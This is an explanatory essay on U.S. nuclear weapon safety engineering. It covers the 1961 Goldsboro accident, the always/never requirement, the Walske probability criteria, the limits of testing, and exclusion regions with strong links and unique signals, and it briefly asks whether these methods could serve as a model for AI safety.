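# Nuclear weapon safety design as a model for AI safety engineering: the always/never requirement, strong links and weak links

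## What does it mean that a nuclear weapon must always work and never go off by accident?

Nuclear weapon safety design aims to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident while leaving it ready for use. Three national laboratories design U.S. nuclear weapons. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that one of them, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, integrates each weapon as a system and is therefore responsible for its overall safety. Since 1968, Sandia's engineers have worked to numerical limits on accidental detonation, and they developed an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety to meet them. Whether that approach can serve as a model for making AI systems safe depends on what problem it solved. An accident in 1961 illustrates that problem.

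### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over North Carolina. The aircraft was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air in case of a Soviet attack. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) puts the break-up between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell from the aircraft near Goldsboro.

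The first bomb went through almost its whole firing sequence. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes the steps from a 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie. The crew would normally have used a lanyard in the cockpit to pull an arming pin, but the twisting of the weapons bay pulled it instead. As the bomb fell away from the aircraft, a generator supplied internal power, pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate because one other switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

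The second bomb fell without a parachute and hit the ground before its timer could start the high-voltage battery. Investigators later found the indicator on its arming switch at "armed". According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia's engineers traced that reading to the shock of impact, which had also broken the contacts needed for a detonation.

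Later accounts disagree on some of this. Brodie wrote that the pin came out of only one bomb, and that the second bomb's high explosive (the conventional charge that starts the nuclear reaction) went off in the mud. According to Sandia's report of February 1961, the firing sequence began in both bombs, and Wolfgang states that neither bomb's high explosive detonated. The 1961 investigators examined the parts themselves, so their account of the pins deserves more trust than a summary written 26 years later. The second arming switch also survived in good enough condition to analyze, which is further evidence against an explosion. The National Security Archive also misnames the switch that held, calling it the T-249. The T-249 was the control box in the aircraft, which operated the switch inside the bomb by sending it 28 volts.

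In 1969 the Sandia engineer Parker Jones reviewed the accident in a memo subtitled "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb". According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), he counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One had no effect in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. Only the fourth, which he called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", prevented a catastrophe. He concluded that the Mark 39 was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert.

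The switch held, but its design gave little reason to expect that it would hold in the next crash. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer remarks that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. That is a fair point about that one night, but the film also mentions thirty-odd incidents in which switches of this type had operated inadvertently. Jason Weaver explains how that could happen in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper on how Sandia assures weapon safety. The switch was driven by a small motor that ran on 28-volt aircraft power, which a loose wire or a short circuit could supply in a crash. A crew member could also knock the control, or play with it out of boredom. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told officials in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "the failure of two wires to cross", and he and Jones seem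 to have the better argument.

The other safeguards failed because accidents frequently mimic the way a crew delivers the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood list this mimicry among the main lessons of the period. A pressure switch, for example, closes at a given height whether the crew released the bomb or the aircraft lost a wing.

### Sealed weapons

Ten years earlier, a crash like this could not have caused a nuclear explosion. The first American weapons kept their nuclear material in a removable capsule, which the crew inserted shortly before use, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood regard this as the safest arrangement ever, because no nuclear weapon existed until somebody assembled one. When a bomber carrying a bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, the capsule was outside the bomb, so the bomb could not produce a nuclear yield.

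The arrangement was slow, and as the fear of a surprise attack grew, the armed services wanted weapons that were ready at once. Wolfgang adds that capsules were hard to keep track of, exposed workers to radiation, and could not be inserted into a missile's warhead in flight. In the late 1950s the laboratories therefore moved to sealed-pit weapons, in which the nuclear material (the "pit") is permanently built in at the factory, so safety came to depend on switches staying open.

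Officials expressed great confidence in the switches. In 1958 documents obtained by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that a crash could set off the high explosive and scatter plutonium over the surrounding area, even without a nuclear yield. A 1959 Sandia study was franker, stating that a weapon in a high state of readiness could never be absolutely safe and that nuclear safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

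Two accidents showed that Strauss was right. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of the weapons detonated on impact and spread radioactive material, and the United States shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation back home. Searchers did not recover a third weapon from the sea until April. On 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, where fire destroyed all four of its weapons and contaminated the ice. The airborne alert programme ended the next day. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 American nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear detonation, and only Palomares and Thule scattered nuclear material widely.

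### Why "always" and "never" pull against each other

The always/never requirement is that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president has authorised its use and must never detonate otherwise. *Stronglinks*, a Sandia Lab News article on the laboratory's safety switches, states it in nearly the same words. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" for the two requirements that American leaders placed on the military commands. For deterrence, those leaders wanted forces that could strike at any hour and under every conceivable circumstance. Sagan thinks they were asking for the impossible.

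Feaver's dilemma concerns organisations, and Weaver applies it to hardware. A weapon should always work when its owner wants it to and never go off at any other time. "Never" covers both accidents, such as a fire or a crash, and deliberate acts by somebody without authority. Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety deals with accidents. The United States guards against unauthorised acts with coded locks and a rule that nobody may have access to a weapon alone.

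The two requirements conflict because the firing signal has to pass through the safety switch, so if the switch sticks open, the weapon is a dud. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers proposed adding environmental sensing devices to missile warheads. These are switches that close only when they sense the acceleration or air pressure of a real launch. According to Weaver, the Army objected that one more switch would make the warhead less reliable.

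The Army's arithmetic was sound. Suppose the signal must pass through $n$ switches in a row. Each switch closes on a genuine command with probability $r$, and an accident wrongly closes each one with probability $q$. If the switches fail independently, an authorised firing gets through with probability $r^n$ and an accidental one with probability $q^n$, so each added switch makes both less likely. Take the invented values $r = 0.999$ and $q = 0.01$. With one switch, 1 authorised firing in 1,000 fails and 1 accident in 100 gets through. With two switches in a row, about 2 authorised firings in 1,000 fail and 1 accident in 10,000 gets through. Wiring the two switches side by side, so that either one is enough, reduces failures to 1 authorised firing in a million but lets about 1 accident in 50 through.

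On these figures, adding a second switch in a row causes one extra dud in a thousand and makes the weapon a hundred times safer in a crash, but only if the switches fail independently. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two safeguards together, so multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would have greatly underestimated the chance that both would fail. Adding switches that one event can defeat together reduces reliability just as much, but improves safety much less than the figures suggest.

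The dispute went beyond the Army. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wrote in 1959 of the need for "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. When Sandia's managers presented the sensing devices as "goofproofers", Air Force officers told them bluntly that they employed no people who goofed off. The National Security Archive (2022) takes this story from a history by the Sandia safety official William Stevens. The Navy insisted for decades on a removable component that a local commander would hold until the decision to fire, which kept some of the old capsule's advantage. Stevens thought the delay made such a procedure intolerable for missiles on submarines.

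Still, readiness and safety do not always conflict. Power, who wanted readiness, and Sandia's engineers, who wanted safety, both objected to the lanyards that extracted the safety pins. Power complained about them in the same 1959 letter and wanted a different arrangement for operational reasons. Two years later the lanyards pulled the pins at Goldsboro, and Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that removed the lanyards.

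Sandia's engineers have never been free to drop the "always" requirement. Marcus Craig, a manager there, told Sandia Lab News that the weapons deter because adversaries know the weapons will work. He described his team's task as providing the required safety "without affecting reliability".

### Normal and abnormal environments

Where each half of the requirement applies depends on the weapon's environment. Every weapon has a document called the stockpile-to-target sequence, which describes the environments it may meet on its way from storage to its target. The 1968 letter that set the numerical limits uses this document to define two classes of environment, and Wolfgang reproduces the definitions. A normal environment is one that the planners expect, such as storage or transport, and in which the weapon should remain fully reliable. An abnormal environment is one that they do not expect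 the weapon to survive in working order. Wolfgang's examples include lightning, submersion in water and burning jet fuel or missile propellant.

So the weapon has to be reliable only in normal environments, but it has to be safe in both normal and abnormal ones. The letter allows at most one accidental detonation per billion weapon lifetimes in normal environments and one per million accidents in abnormal ones. This division makes the always/never requirement much easier to meet. Nobody needs the bomb to work after an aircraft fire, so the designer can let the fire ruin it. Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety relies heavily on this freedom. Some of the parts needed for a detonation are designed to fail early in an accident, before the barriers around them fail.

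Even with these definitions, designers could not list every possible accident. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five weapons had an accident while taxiing in icy conditions at an air base in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons were exposed to extreme cold and intense heat together, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang says the accident showed that designers needed a systematic way to build in safety, rather than designing each weapon for a list of particular environments. Weaver agrees that nobody could plan for every scenario. The designers did know, however, that they wanted no nuclear detonation in any scenario, foreseen or not.

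### The question for AI

People can use a general-purpose AI system for many tasks that nobody specifically designed it to do. The same language model may help one person with a tax form and run commands on another person's server. Its developer faces a demand similar to always/never, because the system should do what its legitimate users ask and should never cause serious harm. This analogy comes from outside the nuclear literature, and none of the accounts above compares weapons with AI.

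There are obvious reasons to doubt that these methods carry over to AI systems. A weapon sits idle for nearly all of its life, whereas people use an AI system all day long. The forbidden event for a weapon is easy to recognise, but serious harm from an AI system could take many forms, some of them hard to tell apart from ordinary work. No document traces a general-purpose AI system from its developer to its last user, as one does for a weapon. A bomb may safely stop working permanently in an unusual situation, which may be exactly when somebody needs an AI system to work. Some of Sandia's methods may not depend on these features of weapons, and the question is which ones do.

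## What do "one in a million" and "one in a billion" mean, and how can anyone claim them?

Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, issued the two limits in 1968: one in a billion per weapon lifetime and one in a million per accident. Engineers call them the Walske criteria. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so nobody could have calculated these figures from past cases. Officials had to choose them, and Sandia then had to find a way to claim it met them.

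### Accidents and natural disasters

In 1955, the Army made an early attempt to choose a number. Its analysts assigned each major American catastrophe of the previous fifty years an equivalent nuclear yield, based on the deaths and damage it caused, and plotted frequency against yield. They reasoned that the country had survived these disasters, so it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

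The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) built on this study. The Project was a military agency, and a "premature" is a detonation before anyone intends one. For peacetime, its analysts accepted about a tenth of the rate of natural disasters:

| Yield of the weapon | Accepted accidental detonations per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
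|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8% |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39% |

The annual figures are for the whole country, not for a single weapon. To turn them into a requirement that a designer could use, the analysts divided by the size of the stockpile. If $a$ is the accepted number of accidents per year, $t$ the years a weapon spends in the stockpile and $N$ the number of such weapons, the accepted probability per weapon lifetime is

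$$P = \frac{a\,t}{N}.$$

Censors removed the real values of $N$. With a hypothetical stockpile of 5,000 weapons in the 100 to 1,000 kiloton range and a ten-year life, $P$ is about 6 in 10 million. The analysts settled on one in 10 million per lifetime for stored weapons of all but the smallest yields.

For weapons ready for use, the analysts accepted the full disaster rate, arguing that a country that wants to be able to retaliate must take some risk. This is the origin of the figures in Weaver's history, a one-in-five chance per decade that a hydrogen bomb would go off and a 100% chance for an atomic bomb. In the 1957 tables, the one-in-five figure is for weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons and the 100% figure is for weapons of less than one kiloton. The analysts thought the results for the smallest weapons were unacceptable and tightened the limits.

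Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, tried to reconstruct the report's reasoning and suspected sloppy work. He assumed that the report allowed accidental detonations to kill as many Americans per year, on average, as natural disasters, roughly 500. At one detonation per 100,000 years, a bomb of over 10 megatons would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. But the report's peacetime figures were already a tenth of the disaster rate, so his method should give 5 million deaths, which is much less absurd for a bomb that size.

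The 1957 document itself contains a better objection. The analysts wrote that people treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, but would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident. Surviving a flood every few years therefore tells us little about how much risk the public would accept from its own weapons.

The analysts also noticed that Sandia's estimates covered only random component failures. They guessed, admitting their knowledge was limited, that human error was about ten times as likely as component failure to cause a detonation. They advised designers to aim for a component failure rate of one tenth of the accepted total.

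### A probability of what?

The same analysts surveyed the armed services' requirements for recent weapons and found them inconsistent in both the numbers and the conditions they applied to. The requirements had hardly improved ten years later. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history of weapon safety, security and control by an engineer who led much of the work, describes the requirement for an anti-missile warhead called the W66. It limited the probability of a premature detonation from random component failure to one in a million during storage, transport and handling, but did not specify whether the limit was per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile.

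According to Weaver, agencies also disagreed about whether to count the chance of an accident. Some assumed an accident had happened and asked how likely the weapon was to detonate. Others multiplied that likelihood by the probability of an accident, which could make a weapon look very safe because it seldom flew, even if it would probably detonate in a crash.

Walske saw a political problem. If one in a million meant per weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk came to one in 100, which no official could defend. (The stockpile was nearer 30,000 weapons, which makes it three in 100.) When he consulted Sandia's engineers, he learned that they had been designing for one in a million per accident involving one weapon. Walske therefore proposed separate limits for accidents and for everyday conditions, and the discussion led to a limit of one in a billion for everyday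 conditions. Ten thousand weapons at one in a billion each give a national risk of one in 100,000, which Stevens describes as probably acceptable.

So the famous billion came from working backwards from a risk that a politician could live with. No engineering result pointed to it.

The per-accident limit also makes designers responsible for how a weapon behaves in a crash and leaves the number of crashes to the armed services. If 32 accidents each involved one weapon that just met the limit, the total risk would be about 1 in 31,000. Ending the airborne alert reduced the national risk without any change to the bombs. Numerical limits for an AI system would also need a unit, though none of these documents makes that comparison.

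### The criteria clause by clause

Walske sent the limits to the Atomic Energy Commission on 14 March 1968. The letter's title, reproduced in *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017), describes them as "MC paragraphs". MC stands for military characteristics, the document that lists what the armed services require of a new weapon. Walske was supplying standard wording for that document.

The requirement limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation "due to" malfunctions of the weapon's components when the weapon receives no input except specified signals, such as those for monitoring and control. It therefore covers a weapon whose parts fail because of age or crash damage, but not one that has received a genuine command.

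For bombs, both limits apply only until the pre-arm signal, which must arrive before the final arming and firing steps can begin. For missile warheads, they apply until launch, when acceleration served as the pre-arm signal, as Wolfgang explains. Between launch and the final arming signal, the letter allows a warhead a much looser limit of one in 10,000. Walske called this a general minimum that planners might need to tighten for a particular weapon.

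The March letter does not define a nuclear detonation. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter revised in 2020, defines it as a release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT. That is about one part in two billion of the yield of a Goldsboro bomb, so in practice any noticeable nuclear yield breaks the rule. The handbook also changes the accident clause slightly by referring to a "credible" accident, so somebody has to decide which accidents are credible.

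The four-pound figure had appeared before the letter, in a 1963 requirement about the high explosive that surrounds the nuclear material. In a crash or fire, this explosive would most likely start to detonate at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if such a detonation does not produce a nuclear yield.

In 1967, one design was found to have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at one particular point, although people generally understood the requirement as one in a million. Defenders of the design argued that a detonation was unlikely to start at that point. If the chance of it starting there was also 1 in 1,000, the combined chance was one in a million. Stevens disliked this argument and thought it showed a fundamental weakness of probabilistic risk assessment, which tends to neglect how the errors in the separate terms combine.

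A second Walske letter, in April 1968, closed the loophole by requiring that, if the explosive detonates from any one point, the probability of a yield above four pounds must not exceed one in a million. Since this limit applies once a detonation has started, at whatever point, designers can no longer count on detonation being unlikely at the dangerous points. The nuclear design must also meet the limit without an added safing device. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reproduces the letter.

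These limits do not cover a deliberate act by an authorised person, because a weapon that receives the right signals is supposed to work. Unauthorised acts fall under separate standards, which have no numbers and require only "positive measures" to prevent such acts. The Department of Energy explained that "prevent" here means to minimise the possibility and is not an absolute assurance. If the analysts of 1957 were right about human error, much of the danger may therefore lie outside the numerical limits.

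The scattering of plutonium had no numerical limit either when Drell's panel reported in 1990. An accident like Palomares breaks none of the limits as long as there is no nuclear yield. Stevens had set up a small group in about 1969 to find a figure for plutonium that the public might accept. The group concluded that the figure would have to be so strict that weapon designers could not tolerate the consequences, and it found deliberate unauthorised acts especially hard to deal with. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) says that no numerical requirement covers an accident that sets off the explosive at several points at once either, although designers must still evaluate the possibility.

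Walske expected his standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon, presumably because he thought the laboratories were already close to meeting them. Sandia's new safety group soon decided that nobody could tell whether they were.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Suppose a device fails with probability $p$ each time it meets an accident, and engineers put it through $n$ independent trials without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would occur only 5% of the time:

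$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a device fails less than once in 1,000 accidents therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One in a million takes three million, and one in a billion takes three billion. If the device fails once, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the engineers need 4.7 million trials to support one in a million.

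The accident record is far too short to support either figure. Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear detonation give an upper bound of about 9% on the probability of one per accident, even if we assume that all the weapons and accidents were alike. In fact, several of the early weapons did not have their nuclear capsule inserted. For normal environments, the requirement is one in a billion per weapon lifetime, but 10,000 complete lifetimes without a detonation would support an upper bound of only about 3 in 10,000.

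Wolfgang says that verifying a failure probability of one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. By the $3/n$ rule, even that is too few. A hundred thousand trials without a failure support an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, which is thirty times too high. Engineers can sometimes manage with fewer samples by measuring how much margin a part has, for example how hot it gets before it fails. But then they have to assume something about the parts that matter, the rare ones that fail much earlier than the rest.

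A worse problem than the number of parts is that the rule holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the accidents the device will meet. Three million fire tests without a failure would reveal little about a crash followed by a fire and a stray voltage. Donnell writes that it is impossible to "test-in" safety. The tests destroy expensive hardware, facilities for some of them do not exist, and no number of tests would be adequate when nobody knows the full range of possible accidents.

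### Why calculation did no better

Contractors for the armed services instead calculated the probability from the design, using fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Stevens saw analyses that put the overall probability at one in a hundred billion or less, even though no data could exist to support their inputs. He called such values minuscule and unsupportable.

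His department tried to find out how hard it would be to do the calculation honestly. To avoid classification problems with an outside contractor, it drew up the wiring of an imaginary electric stove whose switches worked much like those of an early nuclear weapon. The project was called HOTPOINT. Sandia's fastest scientific computer searched for malfunctions that could make the stove unsafe, and early runs suggested far more possible paths to an unsafe condition than anyone could examine.

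Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia's engineers heated the plastics that insulate and support weapon circuits. They found that within a certain range of temperature and time, the material chars and begins to conduct electricity. Once charred, every circuit-board plastic they tested could be expected to cause short circuits between neighbouring parts. After a fire, the circuit diagram no longer described the circuit, so a fault tree based on it could miss a dangerous electrical path. The engineers collected the ruined hardware in a "burned board room" and, according to Weaver, showed it to managers and visiting officials there.

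Stevens concluded that a new approach to safety should not depend on probabilistic arguments. He wanted to put the safety hardware on a table, state how it would behave in an accident and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. His group began asking whether a system would behave in a fire as they had predicted, instead of asking how it would behave. That question is much easier to answer, as long as the designer can choose parts whose behaviour is easy to predict.

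### Multiplying smaller claims

The limits were still probabilities, though, and Sandia had to connect its hardware to them. Its engineers did so by dividing the claim. Weaver and Wolfgang both describe safety subsystems that each fail no more than once in 1,000 times. If the subsystems are independent, two of them in series give one in a million and three give one in a billion:

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}, \qquad 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}.$$

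Donnell says that a weapon needs at least three such subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal environments. This fits the two limits. In normal conditions, all three are intact and the product is one in a billion. In Wolfgang's example, a crash destroys the ordinary safety switch, and the two remaining, tougher subsystems give one in a million.

Two subsystems need 3,000 clean trials each, or 6,000 in all, compared with three million for a single device. Stevens's complaint about combined errors still applies, but the correction is small here. Each 3,000-trial bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so engineers can be only about 90% confident that both hold. About 3,700 clean trials of each subsystem would raise that confidence to 95%.

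Independence is a much larger matter. In general, the probability that subsystems A and B both fail is

$$P(A\text{ fails}) \times P(B\text{ fails, given that }A\text{ has failed}).$$

The multiplication is correct only if B is as reliable in accidents that defeat A as in other accidents. That condition did not hold at Goldsboro, where one event defeated two safeguards. If one accident in 10,000 defeats both subsystems together (a common-cause failure), the chance of losing both is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed figure. Testing each subsystem separately 3,000 times would probably not reveal this.

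Multiplying the failure rates of A and B assumes that the two fail independently, and the engineers cannot test that directly either. To confirm that B fails less than once in 1,000 times when A has failed, they would need about 3,000 accidents in which A failed. If A fails once in 1,000 accidents, that takes three million accidents, the same number as before. They can disable A on purpose and then test B, but this does not reproduce whatever would have made A fail in a real crash.

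Wolfgang notes that independence is not formally one of Walske's requirements. The engineers adopted it because it made the numbers achievable.

### What the claim rests on

Claims of such low probabilities rest mostly on what Donnell calls first principles of physics and chemistry, such as the temperature at which a material melts or how well it conducts electricity. A part that works only while a certain material stays solid will stop working above that material's melting point, whatever started the fire. The safety features are also passive, so they do not need power or a human decision during an accident. Arguments of this kind can cover accidents that nobody has thought of, which no list of tests can do.

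Tests and computer models support the argument. According to Weaver, the laboratories simulate the mechanical, thermal and electrical behaviour of whole weapons as well as single components. These models let engineers examine many more accidents than they could stage. Physical tests calibrate and check the models, and explore complicated accidents that the models cannot represent accurately.

Testing whether a finished part would survive an accident often destroys it, so nobody has tested the parts inside a real weapon this way. Their safety depends on manufacturing them to match the parts that were tested. Donnell therefore lists extra controls on the materials, processes and design changes of the most important components, as well as sampling from the stockpile over the weapon's life.

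None of this measures a risk of one in a million. In 1969 or soon after, Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's California laboratory agreed not to attach probability estimates to their nuclear safety analyses. In 1977, Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, described the aim as a "vanishingly small" risk and gave no figure.

Their colleague Tom Brumleve, an engineer at the same California laboratory and one of the strongest critics of existing weapon safety, favoured setting a national level of risk, dividing it among the activities that contribute to it, and using data from stockpile tests to estimate whether each stayed within its share. Stevens recommended probabilistic models for comparing the risks of different operations, so that money would go where it did most good, and he spent much of his later career on them. This was consistent, because a rough estimate may be good enough to rank two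 risks even if it cannot prove that either is below one in a million.

The Walske criteria are best understood as a design standard expressed as a probability. Nobody can demonstrate by observation that a weapon meets them, but they still have practical force because a design can fail them. If somebody finds a way for a weapon to detonate that would occur in one crash out of 10,000, the weapon does not comply, whatever its test record. The criteria also rule out relying on a single switch if engineers can show only that it fails no more than once in 1,000 times.

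The claim also depends on the argument that the subsystems fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that this argument is wrong, and that if it is, any accident that defeats one subsystem also defeats the other. If each subsystem fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of both failing is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. Drell's panel wrote that meeting the one-in-a-million requirement takes adequate data, careful fault trees and "a certain amount of good judgment". It recommended that teams that include none of the weapon's developers search each design for dangers the developers had overlooked.

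## How do exclusion regions, strong links and weak links keep a weapon safe?

Until the late 1960s, a weapon's safety in a crash depended largely on assumptions about how ordinary parts would break. In two examples from Plummer and Greenwood, engineers assumed that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud, and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and leave the circuit open. These assumptions had no technical basis. A short to ground might leave the weapon working and damage other parts of the circuit, with unpredictable results.

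Besides the problem with charred circuit boards, according to Weaver, Sandia's new safety group showed that wires on opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and that an impact or a stray voltage could force a switch closed.

Plummer and Greenwood think the basic mistake was to rely on burnt insulation and melted solder to keep the weapon safe in an accident. Engineers needed to design the weapon's response to an accident deliberately. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, call doing this for every wire and circuit board prohibitively expensive even for an initial design, and each later modification would have added to the work. Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS) therefore makes safety depend on a few parts whose behaviour engineers can predict, and allows the rest of the weapon to fail in any way. Its principles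 are isolation, incompatibility and inoperability, with independence as a fourth.

### Isolation

The detonators, the high explosive and the circuits that fire them sit inside an exclusion region, which a barrier encloses on all sides. The barrier mainly protects against electricity. Weaver describes it as a complete Faraday cage, a conducting shell that keeps outside electric fields away from its contents. The barrier must block any energy that could cause a nuclear yield above the four-pound limit.

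With this arrangement, stray voltages can appear elsewhere in the weapon, and even on the outside of the barrier, without causing a detonation. *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972), an early Sandia working paper on these ideas, explains that this helps designers because only the small part of the weapon inside the exclusion region has to respond predictably to an accident.

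As Plummer and Greenwood point out, a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to fire it. The barrier therefore has an opening, which a strong link keeps closed until somebody intends to use the weapon. Real barriers also leak a little. Donnell explains that designers choose arming and firing signals unlike the electricity that the aircraft or an accident usually supplies. The more the signals differ from that electricity, the more leakage the designers can tolerate.

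*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) describes three "doors" through which energy could cause an accidental explosion. Front-door energy comes from the weapon's own power source for the detonators, or from another compatible source inside the weapon. Side-door energy comes from something else, such as lightning, and operates the detonators. Back-door energy sets off the high explosive directly, as the impact did at Palomares. Strong links mainly guard the front door, and the rest of the barrier has to keep out side-door energy. If the explosive goes off directly, preventing a nuclear yield depends largely on the one-point safety of the nuclear design.

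### Incompatibility and the strong link

A strong link at rest leaves a gap in the path into the exclusion region. In the first generation, which Sandia developed in the 1970s, the gap was between electrical contacts. In the mechanism Plummer and Greenwood describe, motors or solenoids produce two kinds of movement, and a mechanical part called a discriminator checks the order of the movements against a fixed pattern. The gap closes only if the whole sequence is correct. A monitor shows whether the strong link is open or closed.

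The motors and solenoids run on simple electrical signals, which an accident can easily supply. Such a signal was enough to close a switch like the one at Goldsboro, but a strong link also needs the right pattern of movements, called the unique signal. Designers avoid common forms of electricity elsewhere in the weapon for the same reason. Wolfgang says, for example, that they should not use 440-volt, three-phase power for an enabling signal because it is a common commercial supply.

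A unique signal is usually a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or B. Spray and Cooper compare the process to a maze with two directions at each junction. The correct event moves the mechanism forward one position, while the wrong one leads to a dead end with no way back.

According to Spray and Cooper, a strong link locks if it receives an A where the pattern requires a B, but an input that does not register as either type has no effect, and the link can still advance afterwards. Weaver writes, less precisely, that a strong link locks permanently as soon as it receives an incorrect signal. Once locked, most strong links cannot go forward or return to the start, so a faulty circuit that produces a stream of pulses gets only one attempt. Locking also makes the weapon a dud, which is acceptable after an accident.

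If an accident produced A and B with equal probability at every step, the chance of matching the 24-event pattern would be 1 in $2^{24}$, or about 1 in 16.8 million. Spray and Cooper wanted this chance to be much smaller than the chance that the strong link itself fails, which engineers usually put at about 1 in 1,000.

But Spray and Cooper warn that the wiring, materials and computer programs in a weapon system all make some responses more likely than others, so accidents do not behave like a series of coin tosses. Engineers cannot identify all these tendencies, but they can choose a pattern that such tendencies make harder to produce.

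To see how, suppose that a damaged circuit produces an A with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, and that the pattern contains $k$ As. The chance of a match is

$$p^{k}(1-p)^{24-k}.$$

This is largest when $p = k/24$. If the pattern has 20 As and 4 Bs, a circuit that produces A five times out of six will match it about once in 50,000 attempts. If the pattern has 12 of each, the chance of a match is at most the original 1 in 16.8 million, and any bias towards A or B lowers it.

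The pattern must also mix changes and repeats, so that a source with a regular rhythm soon produces a wrong event. Equal numbers of A and B don't ensure this, because a circuit that alternates (ABABAB...) also produces 12 of each. Spray and Cooper wanted a pattern that no accidental source would be more likely to produce than a purely random one.

### Keeping the signal out of the weapon

These odds would mean very little if the weapon or the aircraft contained a copy of the signal. If a computer on the aircraft held all 24 events in its memory, a single fault could send them in the right order, and the chance of opening the strong link would be the chance of that one fault.

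Spray and Cooper therefore want no stored copy of the pattern in the equipment that carries the signal or at the crew's controls. The crew has to insert it deliberately, for example with a memory key that they keep apart from its reader. The strong link does contain the pattern, usually in the shape of its steel teeth, much as a door lock contains the shape of its key. This is acceptable because the teeth only check a signal and cannot send one.

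The same reasoning restricts how the equipment transmits the signal. Spray and Cooper require each event to travel separately. A modern data link could easily carry all 24 events in one message, but a computer might then fetch that message by mistake while retrieving something else. They allow error correction only if it treats every event alike, because a program that corrected each garbled event according to its place in the sequence would have to contain the pattern.

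If the designers follow these rules, they do not need to know how the equipment between the crew and the strong link would behave in a crash. Spray and Cooper imagine an accident that connects a microphone circuit to the strong link's wires. Speech carries far more information than 24 events, but the strong link would respond only to how long somebody held down the microphone switch, so "yes" and "no" might both register as the same short pulse.

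The pattern is usually not secret, because it protects against accidents and what Spray and Cooper call the "friendly fiddler", a crew member who plays with the controls. Somebody who wanted to set off a weapon could look the pattern up, so separate measures have to stop them. Secrecy doesn't help against accidents, so encrypting the signal doesn't make the weapon safer in a crash, although it may be necessary for security.

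### Why sensors were not enough

Sensors of acceleration or air pressure may be simpler because they need no code, but they cannot detect every accident. Sandia's engineers had promoted such sensors in the 1950s, and the 1972 working paper still classed them as a type of strong link. They can distinguish a missile launch from a fire or a slow crash, but a tumbling missile may produce the same reading as one accelerating in a straight line. Even a perfect sensor cannot distinguish an accidental drop, like the one at Goldsboro, from a deliberate one.

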